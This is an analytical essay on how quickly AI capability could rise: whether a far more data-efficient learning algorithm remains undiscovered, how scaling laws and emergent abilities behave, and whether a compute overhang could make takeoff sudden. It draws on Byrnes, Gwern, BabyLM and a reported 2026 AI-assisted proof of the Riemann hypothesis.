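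Byrnes draws nearly the opposite conclusion about takeoff from the same history. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have added less than a factor of ten. This suggests to him that once researchers have the right basic method, they quickly get close to the best it can do. A different and much better kind of learner might therefore become powerful without a long period of slow refinement. He expects such a learner to depend much less on training data and to need very little compute, which would make its rise even more sudden.

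Byrnes doesn't consider the history of language models very strong evidence, and the caution seems justified. Slow progress after 2018 could mean that transformers were already close to their limit, but it could also mean that further improvements are hard to find. In the second case, researchers working on a new kind of learner might also spend years refining it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea that helps only at large scale may look mediocre in a small experiment, so researchers may need a lot of compute to recognise it.

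The importance of data does not guarantee a slow takeoff either. The usual argument for a slow takeoff is that AI would need millions of recorded examples from every occupation, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that this and other bottlenecks would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, notes that much past work on datasets consisted of trying a change and measuring whether the model improved. Automated researchers could do a lot of that. However, most of the datasets in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages, and better selection from a fixed archive must eventually stop helping.

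How much data an AI system needs also depends partly on how efficiently it learns. If Patel is right that models have become only slightly better at learning from a given amount of data, current systems may need huge datasets because they learn inefficiently. The evidence that capability comes from data would then apply to current learning algorithms, but might not hold for one that needed far fewer examples.

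## Whether a much better learning algorithm is still undiscovered

If today's systems need enormous datasets only because they learn inefficiently, a better learning algorithm may still be undiscovered. But a late jump in capability requires an algorithm that is short, far better than current ones and still unknown. The main evidence for such an algorithm is that children learn to speak from far less language than today's systems need.

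### A child's words and a model's tokens

BabyLM is a yearly contest in training language models on small amounts of text. Its organisers estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. Trinity Large, the open model trained on 17 trillion tokens, learned from roughly 13 trillion words, at three quarters of a word per token, which is about 150,000 times the upper estimate for a child. Reading does little to close this gap, since an adult who finished a 100,000-word book every week for fifty years would add only 260 million words.

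This comparison is unfair to the model, which also learned far more than any child. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the writer Gwern Branwen doubts that anyone alive would come close to a language model on the broad range of questions in the usual tests. To compare sample efficiency, meaning how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of data, we would have to hold either the skill or the data fixed. In narrow comparisons of that kind, Gwern thinks networks do about as well as brains. One of his examples is an experiment that compared the vision of chicks raised in virtual reality with a transformer's. He is puzzled that models trained on so much data still make simple errors, while people generalise well from much less.

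### Evolution, the senses and curiosity

A common reply is that evolution has already done much of a child's learning, but the size of the genome limits how much knowledge evolution could have passed on. Functional human DNA fits into about 83 megabytes. By the scaling formula that Finzi and colleagues use, a very large language model extracts that much structure from roughly its first billion tokens. So even if all of this DNA stored the kind of knowledge that text contains, it would replace less than a ten-thousandth of Trinity Large's training text.

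The megabytes of information that evolution selected may be much more useful than those a network learns. If so, evolution mainly gave us a better way of learning rather than a stock of facts, and that way of learning fits into tens of megabytes. The reply therefore explains where the human advantage came from, but gives little reason to think a machine couldn't have it too.

Another reply is that children also see, hear and touch. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that a four-year-old has taken in more bytes through the eyes than the largest language models get from text. Gwern answers that most of those bytes are redundant, as when someone sits in a room looking at a screen, and that an image contains about as much information as a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. People who are born deaf or blind often have normal fluid intelligence, which would be surprising if sensory bandwidth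 were critical. This shows that people can do without one of the senses, but not that the senses together contribute nothing. Adding pictures has not helped small models much so far. In BabyLM's 2024 contest, no model trained on both images and text beat the organisers' baselines.

Children can also choose what to learn, by asking questions and trying things out. In theory, a learner that picks its own examples can need exponentially fewer of them. Gwern doubts that children choose well, because they may watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game almost at random. These are casual observations, and they leave out the adults who answer a child's questions at the right moment. Watching one video many times may also be less wasteful than it looks, since repeating examples helps neural networks that have little data.

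### Training on little text

Entrants in the BabyLM competition may train their models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version, and score them on tests of grammar and language understanding. The 2023 winners used a modified transformer that learns by filling in hidden words, and on these tests it beat models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried arranging the text from easy to hard, but mostly gained little. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, combined filling in hidden words with predicting the next one.

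The organisers also found that scores in 2024 rose strongly with the amount of computation. The 2023 winners had gone through the text hundreds of times. In 2025 the organisers limited everyone to ten passes, partly so that the contest would reward better learning instead of more computation.

Companies have started to care about the same problem, because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that going through a text up to four times is nearly as good as having fresh text, after which the benefit fades. Konwoo Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how far one could get with 200 million tokens and no limit on computation. They made two main changes:

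1. They used about 30 times the usual weight decay. This shrinks all the weights a little at every step, which makes it harder for a large network to memorise its text.
2. They trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions.

The combination needs an estimated 5.17 times less data than the baseline, based on extrapolation to ever larger networks. A single network, eight times smaller than the group and trained to imitate it, kept 83% of the benefit from averaging.

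NanoGPT Slowrun, a public contest that began in early 2026, gives entrants 100 million tokens to train on. Within weeks, its organisers reported that a group of networks with 18 billion weights in total had learned as much from these tokens as ordinary training does from a billion. The group had 180 weights per token, while developers who want to use computation efficiently use about one weight for every 20 tokens. A brain with 10<sup>14</sup> connections that has heard 84 million words has over a million connections per word.

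All of these improvements are short. A larger weight decay changes one number, and averaging takes a few lines of code. They reduce the data needed by a factor of five or ten, mostly by using more computation. It is unclear how much of the human advantage this covers, because nobody has measured how much more data models need than humans to reach the same skill.

### Puzzles without pretraining

Some researchers don't use a large body of text at all. They usually test on ARC, a collection of puzzles that François Chollet designed so that knowing many facts would help little. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

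*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, 2025) presented CompressARC, a method that trains a network from random weights on only the puzzle being solved. Training looks for the shortest description of that puzzle, counting the bits needed to set up the network and correct its output. Correcting the missing answer adds no bits, so any output is allowed there, and a short description tends to fill it in by the same rule as the examples. This is similar to Solomonoff induction, but with gradient descent in place of a search through all programs. The network has about 76,000 weights and takes around 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles. Liao and Gu built in some knowledge about grids, for example that a rule usually still holds if colours are swapped.

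The Tiny Recursive Model, described in Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025), scored higher with a two-layer network of 7 million weights. The network keeps a draft answer and a scratchpad. It revises the scratchpad several times, then the draft, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. It solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC's first set and 8% in the harder second set, more than several language models of the time that were over 10,000 times as large. After training on 1,000 difficult sudokus, it solved 87% of new ones.

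The organisation behind ARC examined a similar, slightly older system and found that its elaborate brain-inspired structure contributed little. Most of the gain came from refining the answer repeatedly. Large language models have since scored far higher on both sets of puzzles. The small models show that a short learner can learn a lot from little data in a narrow domain whose symmetries its designers understand. Neither can process language, so they provide little evidence about whether the same is possible in general.

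### Gwern's catapult

Gwern suggests that the only thing missing may be the right way to train. In his view, current networks quickly find a solution that memorises a great deal and combines many shortcuts, which keeps them from finding the underlying rule. He takes a clue from "grokking", in which a small network learning a type of arithmetic may first memorise all its examples and fail on every new one. If training goes on long enough, the network sometimes starts to get new examples right, because it has moved to a simpler, general solution.

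To get the same effect in a language model, Gwern would train a network of 10 to 100 trillion weights on only about 100 million carefully chosen words. He would repeatedly raise the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights, to a very high level and then lower it. The high rate would "catapult" the network out of its current solution, and lowering it would let the network settle into a better one. He expects the network to do badly on most tests until late in training and to remember few facts even then.

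One pass over 130 million tokens with a model of 100 trillion weights takes about 8 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. A hundred passes would take roughly twenty times as much computation as training the example model with 70 billion weights on a trillion tokens. Large companies could afford that, though the weights alone would take up 200 terabytes. Gwern proposes a cheaper trial first, in which researchers would train small models on arithmetic and measure, on only the hardest problems, whether the new schedule makes errors fall faster as models grow.

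Gwern calls the proposal speculative, and he knows of essentially no research on language models of this size. But it does suggest how a much better learner could go unnoticed. Early experiments would look like failures, and most developers would stop them. If he is right, the new learner is hardly longer than the old one but needs a huge network, so someone with a single computer could not use it at full scale.

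### Programs that look for learning rules

Researchers can use a computer to search for a better learning algorithm, as Esteban Real and colleagues did in *AutoML-Zero* (2020). Each program had three initially empty parts, one to set up the memory, one to predict and one to learn. The search copied the better programs, changed the copies at random and discarded the oldest programs. It built the programs from basic mathematical operations such as adding and multiplying matrices.

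Even for very simple tasks, as few as one program in 10<sup>12</sup> was any good. The search still rediscovered a two-layer neural network that learns by gradient descent, the method behind nearly all current systems, and then improved it with known tricks such as averaging the weights over time. The final programs were a few dozen lines long. The search could have found a different kind of algorithm but arrived at roughly what people already had, although this was more likely because it had so many matrix operations to build with.

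Xiangning Chen and colleagues (2023) later ran a search only for ways to adjust the weights. It led to Lion, a rule that uses only the direction of each change, not its size. Lion fits into a few lines, but the search found a longer program, and people had to remove the parts that did nothing. Lion needed as little as a fifth of the computation on one image task and performed about as well as the standard method on language.

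In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a different kind of rule for reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*. The rule is itself a neural network. It takes in what an agent predicted and what rewards followed, and outputs what the agent should have predicted and done. The team trained this network on many agents at once, adjusting it to increase the rewards they earned. The resulting rule beat all the human-designed ones on a benchmark of 57 Atari games, and it also worked well on games that weren't used to train it.

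This rule consists of several hundred thousand weights, which take up a few megabytes, and nobody has reduced it to a formula. As with AlphaZero, the code that produced the weights is much shorter, but anyone who starts from that code has to repeat the search.

AI agents that write code have brought the search back to readable programs. In February 2026 another DeepMind team, Zun Li and colleagues, had a language model rewrite algorithms that learn to play games with hidden information, such as poker. The model found versions that beat the best human designs, using mechanisms that people would probably not have tried. In March, Karpathy let an agent edit a training script for about two days, testing each idea with a five-minute run. The agent tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut nanochat's training time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Most of these changes corrected settings,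 such as how fast the weight decay should change, and each took a line or two.

Searches over code have so far found short improvements to known methods. None has yet found a general learner many times better than current ones. But the short test runs of Karpathy's agent favour small refinements, as Parameter Golf does, so the agent's results are weak evidence against a larger discovery.

### Byrnes's case against language models

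Byrnes is the best-known defender of the view that a very different learner remains to be found. In *Foom & Doom 1* he claims that language models lack the "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and will never reach superintelligence, whatever training or software people add. He describes the current approach as a workaround in which companies make up for the missing core with huge amounts of computation and engineering. His standard for real AGI is a system that could found a company and bring it to a billion dollars of revenue a year with no help from people, just as people can with no help from any other species.

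Byrnes illustrates the difference with robots. He expects that nobody will need to develop control software for each new robot, whereas an economist might expect humans to do that work and an AI researcher might expect future AI to do it. A person learns to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours, and Byrnes thinks a system with the right learning algorithm would too.

Byrnes doesn't argue in the essay for the prediction that language models will fall short, but he gave more of his reasons in an interview in February 2026. He thinks language models get their ability mainly by imitating what people wrote, while brains learn from rewards and by planning. He believes that millions of people in a sealed world would invent language, science and technology over thousands of years, but that millions of language models in the same position would not. A model can hold a new idea in its context window,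 the text it is currently working with, but its weights stay the same. Byrnes therefore expects it to struggle when it has to keep building new ideas on other new ideas for months.

An obvious answer is to train the next model on what the last one worked out. Byrnes replies that the models' mistakes would also get into the weights and lead to further mistakes. Whether this happens depends on how well developers can filter out the mistakes, which is easier in programming and mathematics than in most fields.

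He also no longer says that language models will "plateau", since they may keep improving at many things, and he admitted that their recent abilities would probably have surprised him. He attributes their programming skill partly to the billions that companies spend on specialised training data. That explanation makes his claim harder to test, because almost any success could be attributed to similar examples in the training data.

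### "Someone would have found it"

The usual objection to Byrnes is that a far better method would be worth so much that someone would already have found it. The record of rival designs partly supports this. Gwern notes that the curves relating size to error look similar for transformers and for convolutional networks, an older design for images, and that lasting improvements have been rare. None of the learning rules biologists consider plausible for the brain has clearly beaten the standard one. In 2024, Nvidia researchers compared a transformer with 8 billion weights to a hybrid of a transformer and Mamba, a newer design that reads text in order with a memory of fixed size. The hybrid scored only 2.65 points higher on average across 12 tests.

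Byrnes points to transformers and LSTMs as the exception, because their curves differ, a difference Gundlach and colleagues also measured. The other designs had similar results, but they cover a small part of the possibilities, since nearly all of them learn by gradient descent and often from the same data. Their results suggest that changing only the network yields little, and are weaker evidence about a learner that works on other principles.

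Byrnes admits that very profitable inventions rarely arrive many years after they become possible, but it has happened with wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and, in 2025, a new shape of baseball bat. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. Byrnes's favourite comparison is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that implies tight limits on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Nobody has proved it, despite a million-dollar prize, but a proof could still exist, and it needn't be complicated, since many proofs are elegant once someone has found them.

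### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes wrote this in 2025. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis. He published it only as code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that both the statement and the proof are correct.

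The work took about six weeks. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge's timeline starts with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and Claude then supplied much of what was needed to carry them over. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps:

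1. The hard part shows that a certain weighted sum over primes can't rise above a given limit, over long stretches of numbers.
2. If the hypothesis were false, the sum would have to break this limit somewhere in those stretches.
3. A known symmetry then completes the proof.

The first version was extremely long, but it soon became much shorter. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, and Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, give these line counts:

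| Version | Date | Lines, with comments | Lines of code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 November | 17.5 million | 14.7 million |
| Trimmed by volunteers | 26 November | 13.7 million | – |
| Readable edition | 25 November | 478,000 | 300,000 |
| Compact edition | 25 November | 113,000 | 76,000 |

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic wrote the two short editions, again with Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the compact edition passed all his checks and proves exactly the same theorems, so the original was nearly 200 times as long as it had to be. Alpöge first said the original was over 250,000 pages long, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this was a joke and the real number is about 60,000. At the same number of lines per page,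 the compact edition would fill about 300 pages.

As with training scripts, these counts leave out the library. The proof relies on Mathlib, Lean's collection of known mathematics, which has a few million lines. Much of the original was similar library material. Jay reports that the final argument used only 6.6% of the original, and that many of the other parts were established theories that nobody had yet entered into Lean.

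Nobody knows how short the proof can get. Alpöge expects it to become far simpler. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves out the difficult arithmetic bound, and Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses without proving them outright. Dehaye is less optimistic for now. He counted more than 2,000 further edits after the readable edition appeared, but its length stayed at about 480,000 lines, and he thinks shortening it further will need a new idea.

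Kolmogorov complexity doesn't help us decide whether a proof is simple. A short program could try all possible proofs in order until it found one, so every theorem with a short statement has a proof of low complexity. People call a proof elegant when it is short and they can follow it, much as a useful learner has to be short and fast enough to run.

The outcome supports part of Byrnes's comparison. People had missed the proof for 167 years despite the fame and the money, so the failure to find a better learner doesn't show that none exists. His suggestion that the answer might be simple has less support so far. The shortest complete proof is still a long technical text that relies on a large library, though it is only ten days old.

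### Whether language models will find the successor

The proof matters more for another objection to Byrnes, that language models will discover any new kind of learner themselves. He replied that he expected language models to be useful tools in the search, like Google and PyTorch, and that he didn't much care who made the discovery because his concern is with what happens afterwards.

The first answer now looks weak, because Claude did more than a search engine does. Alpöge, an expert who had prepared for this problem since his student days, wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof also counts against the claim that language models can't build new ideas on top of one another while their weights stay fixed. Claude's results went into Lean files, where later steps could rely on them without deriving them again, so the model had a kind of long-term memory outside its weights.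 On the other hand, many of the tools came from existing mathematics, a person chose the direction, and six weeks is much less than the centuries in Byrnes's sealed world.

Hardly anyone expected the proof so soon. Mowshowitz notes that as recently as July, forecasters expected one in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they still expected it around 2035. In a comment Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky concludes that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI.

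How well AI research fits that description depends on what researchers are looking for. Lean can check a proof quickly and with near certainty. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) reports that checking the 166-page paper in Lean took 17 hours. It estimates that doing the same by hand would take 132,800 hours of work. There is no such test for a new learning algorithm. Some ideas help only in large networks, where a training run can take months and cost many millions of dollars.

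A learner that needed a thousand times less data would be easier to recognise. Researchers could train it on 100 million words and compare it with the best BabyLM or Slowrun entries, a test that takes hours or days on a few chips. Agents could run thousands of these tests, and Karpathy's experiment shows that they already do this on a smaller scale. They would miss a learner like the one Gwern describes, which looks like a failure until late in a very large run. But if the better learner is as short and efficient as Byrnes believes, automated research should be good at finding it.

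## What happens when growing compute reaches what a known algorithm needs

Current learning algorithms might reach human level with enough computing power, so researchers may not need a better one. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, points out that takeoff could then be continuous even if intelligence has a simple core, because the speed of progress would depend on hardware. This assumes that capability rises smoothly with compute, which is true of some measures but not others.

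### What ten times more compute buys

For a fixed learner, a language model's loss falls smoothly as training compute grows. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that it follows a power law, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The usual form today, which Gundlach and colleagues also fitted to their transformers and LSTMs, is

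$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where C is the training compute. For a modern transformer, α was 0.093 and the unavoidable loss, L<sub>∞</sub>, was 1.9 nats, so ten times more compute multiplies the avoidable loss by 10<sup>−0.093</sup>, or about 0.81.

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.5 nats, of which 0.6 is avoidable. Ten times the compute reduces the avoidable part to 0.48 and the total to 2.38. The geometric average of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from 8.2% to 9.2%. Another tenfold increase reduces the loss only to 2.29. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, each tenfold increase takes about 20 months.

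The exponent varies between experiments. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper on the Chinchilla model, trained over 400 networks, and their results imply an exponent of 0.154. The first factor of ten would then reduce the loss to 2.32. They also separate the avoidable loss into two parts:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

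N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens, and this formula has its own constants. A larger network reduces only the middle term, so if the supply of text runs out, the last term stops shrinking and more compute helps less and less. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) found a mistake in the published constants, but the corrected ones still support increasing weights and data in equal proportion.

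No theorem guarantees that the curve continues. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the power law as a local empirical model. But the power law has extrapolated well. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, which describes one of a series of open models, reports that the Marin team registered a forecast in advance for the final loss of the largest training run in the series. The forecast used 300 times less compute than that run and was accurate to within 0.2%.

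The length of the learner doesn't appear in either formula, so a short learner gives no reason to expect a break in the loss.

### Abilities that seem to appear from nowhere

Nobody buys a model for its loss, and success on particular tasks can look much less smooth. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They listed dozens of examples, including these:

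| Ability | Model | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding eight-digit numbers, with written intermediate steps | LaMDA, 40 million weights | 9 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Beating chance on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

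In the last example, people suspected the algorithm when only compute was missing. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on the one-shot version of the test, and its developers thought the network's design or training objective might be to blame. PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design and about eight times the compute.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that such jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets an answer of L tokens entirely right with probability of about p<sup>L</sup>, which stays near zero and then climbs steeply even if p improves steadily. Multiple-choice scoring has a similar effect. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 24% and another option 26% gets no credit, but a slight improvement earns it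 full credit.

Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of these two kinds of scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, and the jump became a smooth rise. When they used more test questions, even the small models scored above chance under the original scoring. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will usually score zero on a test of a hundred. Gaps between model sizes add to the impression of a jump, since the two largest GPT-3 models available to them had 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights.

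Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of this. On six of their tasks, the loss improved in small models whose accuracy was still at chance. But they pointed out that this improvement didn't predict the scale at which accuracy would start to rise. The reply also doesn't solve the practical problem, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a customer who needs correct sums will still see the jump.

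### What later work found

Forecasters now often predict a model's task scores by extrapolating the probability it gives to correct answers, then using other models' results to convert that probability into accuracy. Marin uses this method for Delphi, where accuracy stays near chance below about 10<sup>21</sup> operations while the probabilities steadily improve. Meta used a similar method for its Llama 3 models, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a study in which continuous scores made results on five benchmarks over 80% predictable from 0.01% of the target compute.

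Loss is often an unreliable predictor of task scores. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

Some jumps also remain under continuous scoring. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seeds, yet at many sizes they formed two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. The groups remained distinct when the team measured loss instead of accuracy. The share of successful runs rose gradually with network size, but someone who trained only one network of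 each size would probably see a sudden jump, at a size that depended partly on luck. Networks with fewer than three layers never learned the method, so there was also a real threshold.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a model when this happens, using language models with 14 million to 410 million weights and ten training runs per size. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. The probability of the correct answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model, at a different time in each run. In the same interval, the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied these attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version could do most of the task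 too.

A network can acquire a narrow skill abruptly while its overall loss falls smoothly, probably because the loss averages over a huge number of skills that the network learns at different times. In an artificial task with only 16 separate rules, Baherwani and colleagues could see individual drops in the total loss. With many thousands of rules, each drop would be too small to notice. General capability would jump only if the network learned many skills at about the same time.

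### Grokking

Grokking, the late switch from memorising to generalising that Gwern hopes to use, might do this. Power, Burda and colleagues first described it in *Grokking* (2022). Some of their networks went from chance to perfect scores on new examples, and took longer when there was less data. They trained a two-layer transformer on small tables of calculations, which it went through many times, whereas language models usually see most of their text only once.

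Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for the same effect in OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights. They compared ten versions saved during training and found that the loss levelled off at different times for different groups of text. Performance on related test questions improved later, with longer delays for harder material. They found no single moment when the whole model began to generalise. The leaps in their graphs are partly a product of their method, because they grouped test questions by when the model started answering them correctly and mostly left out those it never learned.

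Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, found similar delays for five kinds of grammatical rule. They compared test sentences whose key phrase had occurred in the recent training text with ones where it had not. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, notes that no study has shown that the quantitative results on grokking carry over to large-scale training. So far, only small networks trained on narrow tasks are known to generalise suddenly across everything they are learning. In a model with billions of weights, the evidence is for many small delayed improvements, which would not make its general ability jump.

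### Long tasks

Success on long tasks can rise quickly without any sudden change in the network. Suppose a task has 100 steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. It then succeeds with probability p<sup>100</sup>. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to calculate the longest task that a model completes with probability s, which is ln s / ln p steps. For s = 50%:

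| Accuracy per step | Success on 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 98% | 13% | 34 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

A modest improvement in accuracy on single steps, from 90% to 99%, raises the chance of getting 100 steps in a row right from one in 38,000 to 37%. If someone can check the results, 37% is already very useful, because ten independent attempts will include at least one success 99% of the time.

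How sudden this looks depends on how fast the error rate falls. Sinha and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of software tasks leading models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling every seven months. In the formula, this corresponds to halving the error rate every seven months. Accuracy per step would then take almost two years to rise from 90% to 99%. Success on the 100-step task would go from 0.6% to 28% in 14 months, with the error rate still halving every seven months.

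Real models don't have a constant error rate. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without reasoning first, got the whole sequence right less than half the time. The models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, and larger networks did not fix this.

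Training models to reason before answering did fix it. When they had to do many steps in one turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while R1, its reasoning version, could do more than 100. GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, managed over 2,100. The improvement from V3 to R1 came from a change in training method, so it is not an example of compute alone producing a jump.

### Algorithms that gain from scale

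More compute can also make some algorithms more valuable. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* builds on the work of Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. An algorithm is scale-independent if it reduces the compute needed by the same factor, such as two, at every compute budget, and scale-dependent if that factor changes with the budget.

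Forethought estimates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. It used estimates that differ somewhat from those in the current version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. If nobody had trained with more than 10<sup>18</sup> operations, Forethought calculates that the gain would have been only 155-fold, with a doubling about every 13 months. This comparison may still understate the role of scale, because Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts networks as a constant twofold gain, while two studies cited by Forethought found larger gains that grew with compute.

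A scale-dependent algorithm need not cause a jump. Suppose the losses of two learners follow power laws with different exponents, and the curves cross at some compute budget. If developers switch to the better-scaling learner at that budget, loss falls faster as compute grows further, but it doesn't drop suddenly. It would drop suddenly if they switched much later, for instance because nobody had found the better learner yet.

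Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers may have a sharper threshold. Forethought points out that it works only if the model already succeeds often enough for training to reinforce those successes. On the 100-step task, a model with 90% accuracy per step would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts, while one with 95% would succeed about once in 170. A small improvement in the model could therefore make a known method practical, and the method would then improve the model further. Forethought thinks this kind of training probably depends strongly on scale but has found no conclusive evidence.

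Forethought also asks what would happen if total compute stopped growing and AI systems could improve only the algorithms. Past progress would then be less encouraging than it seems, because much of it depended on growing compute. But the next increase in compute might also make previously useless algorithms worthwhile, and we can't infer from past rates how many of these there are. Both points seem right, so historical rates of algorithmic progress are a poor guide to a software-driven takeoff and could be either too high or too low. While compute keeps growing, however, a strongly scale-dependent algorithm should be hard to miss. For example, Forethought says that even a badly written transformer would be obviously better than an LSTM at 2026 budgets.

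### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the overall trend has changed on four measures: an index that combines many benchmarks, the logarithm of METR's task length, a measure of mathematics, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It checked how well each curve predicted the following six months, then added the next data point and repeated the test.

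Three of the measures had clearly accelerated since 2023. Two straight lines fit best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which began to appear in 2024. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so the data don't determine an exact growth rate. WeirdML showed no acceleration, possibly because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

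This is the best evidence here that progress can depart from its trend without a new kind of network. But developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer at about the same time, so it doesn't isolate the effect of compute. The three measures also consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Progress in other fields may not have sped up as much.

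### How sudden the arrival could be

Whether an emergent ability counts as a discontinuity depends on the measure. AI Impacts compares a jump with the earlier trend, but a score that has stayed at chance for years has no upward trend to compare with, so any rise looks enormous. The same models' loss may show no jump. It is more useful to measure the change in years of compute growth. PaLM used eight times as much compute as GPT-3, which is about a year and a half of growth at 4.1-fold a year. That is a short time for an ability to appear, though not overnight.

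A developer can also use much more compute at once than one would expect from the trend. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training because DeepMind ran thousands of chips in parallel. Performance can therefore rise very fast within one training run, even if the result is close to what others would have expected from that much compute.

A short learning algorithm that people already know therefore gives little reason to predict a break in the trend. Particular abilities could still become useful within a year or two, and a method that starts to work only above some level of reliability could make several of them arrive close together. Without such a method, differences between tasks should spread the change out. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every seven months, going from tasks of ten steps to tasks of a thousand will take almost four years. At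 two to three times that speed, it would take roughly 15 to 23 months.

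## What happens when the algorithm is found after the compute exists

When people already know the algorithm, they have to wait for compute, and capability mostly rises along with it. But companies could also fill huge data centres with chips for language models before someone finds a different algorithm that needs only a small fraction of them. The surplus would be a compute overhang, which is the main reason to think that a short algorithm could cause a sudden jump in capability.

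### The argument and its premises

The argument has four premises:

1. A learner that can reach human level is short.
2. A few insights are enough to find it.
3. By the time someone finds it, much more compute exists than it needs.
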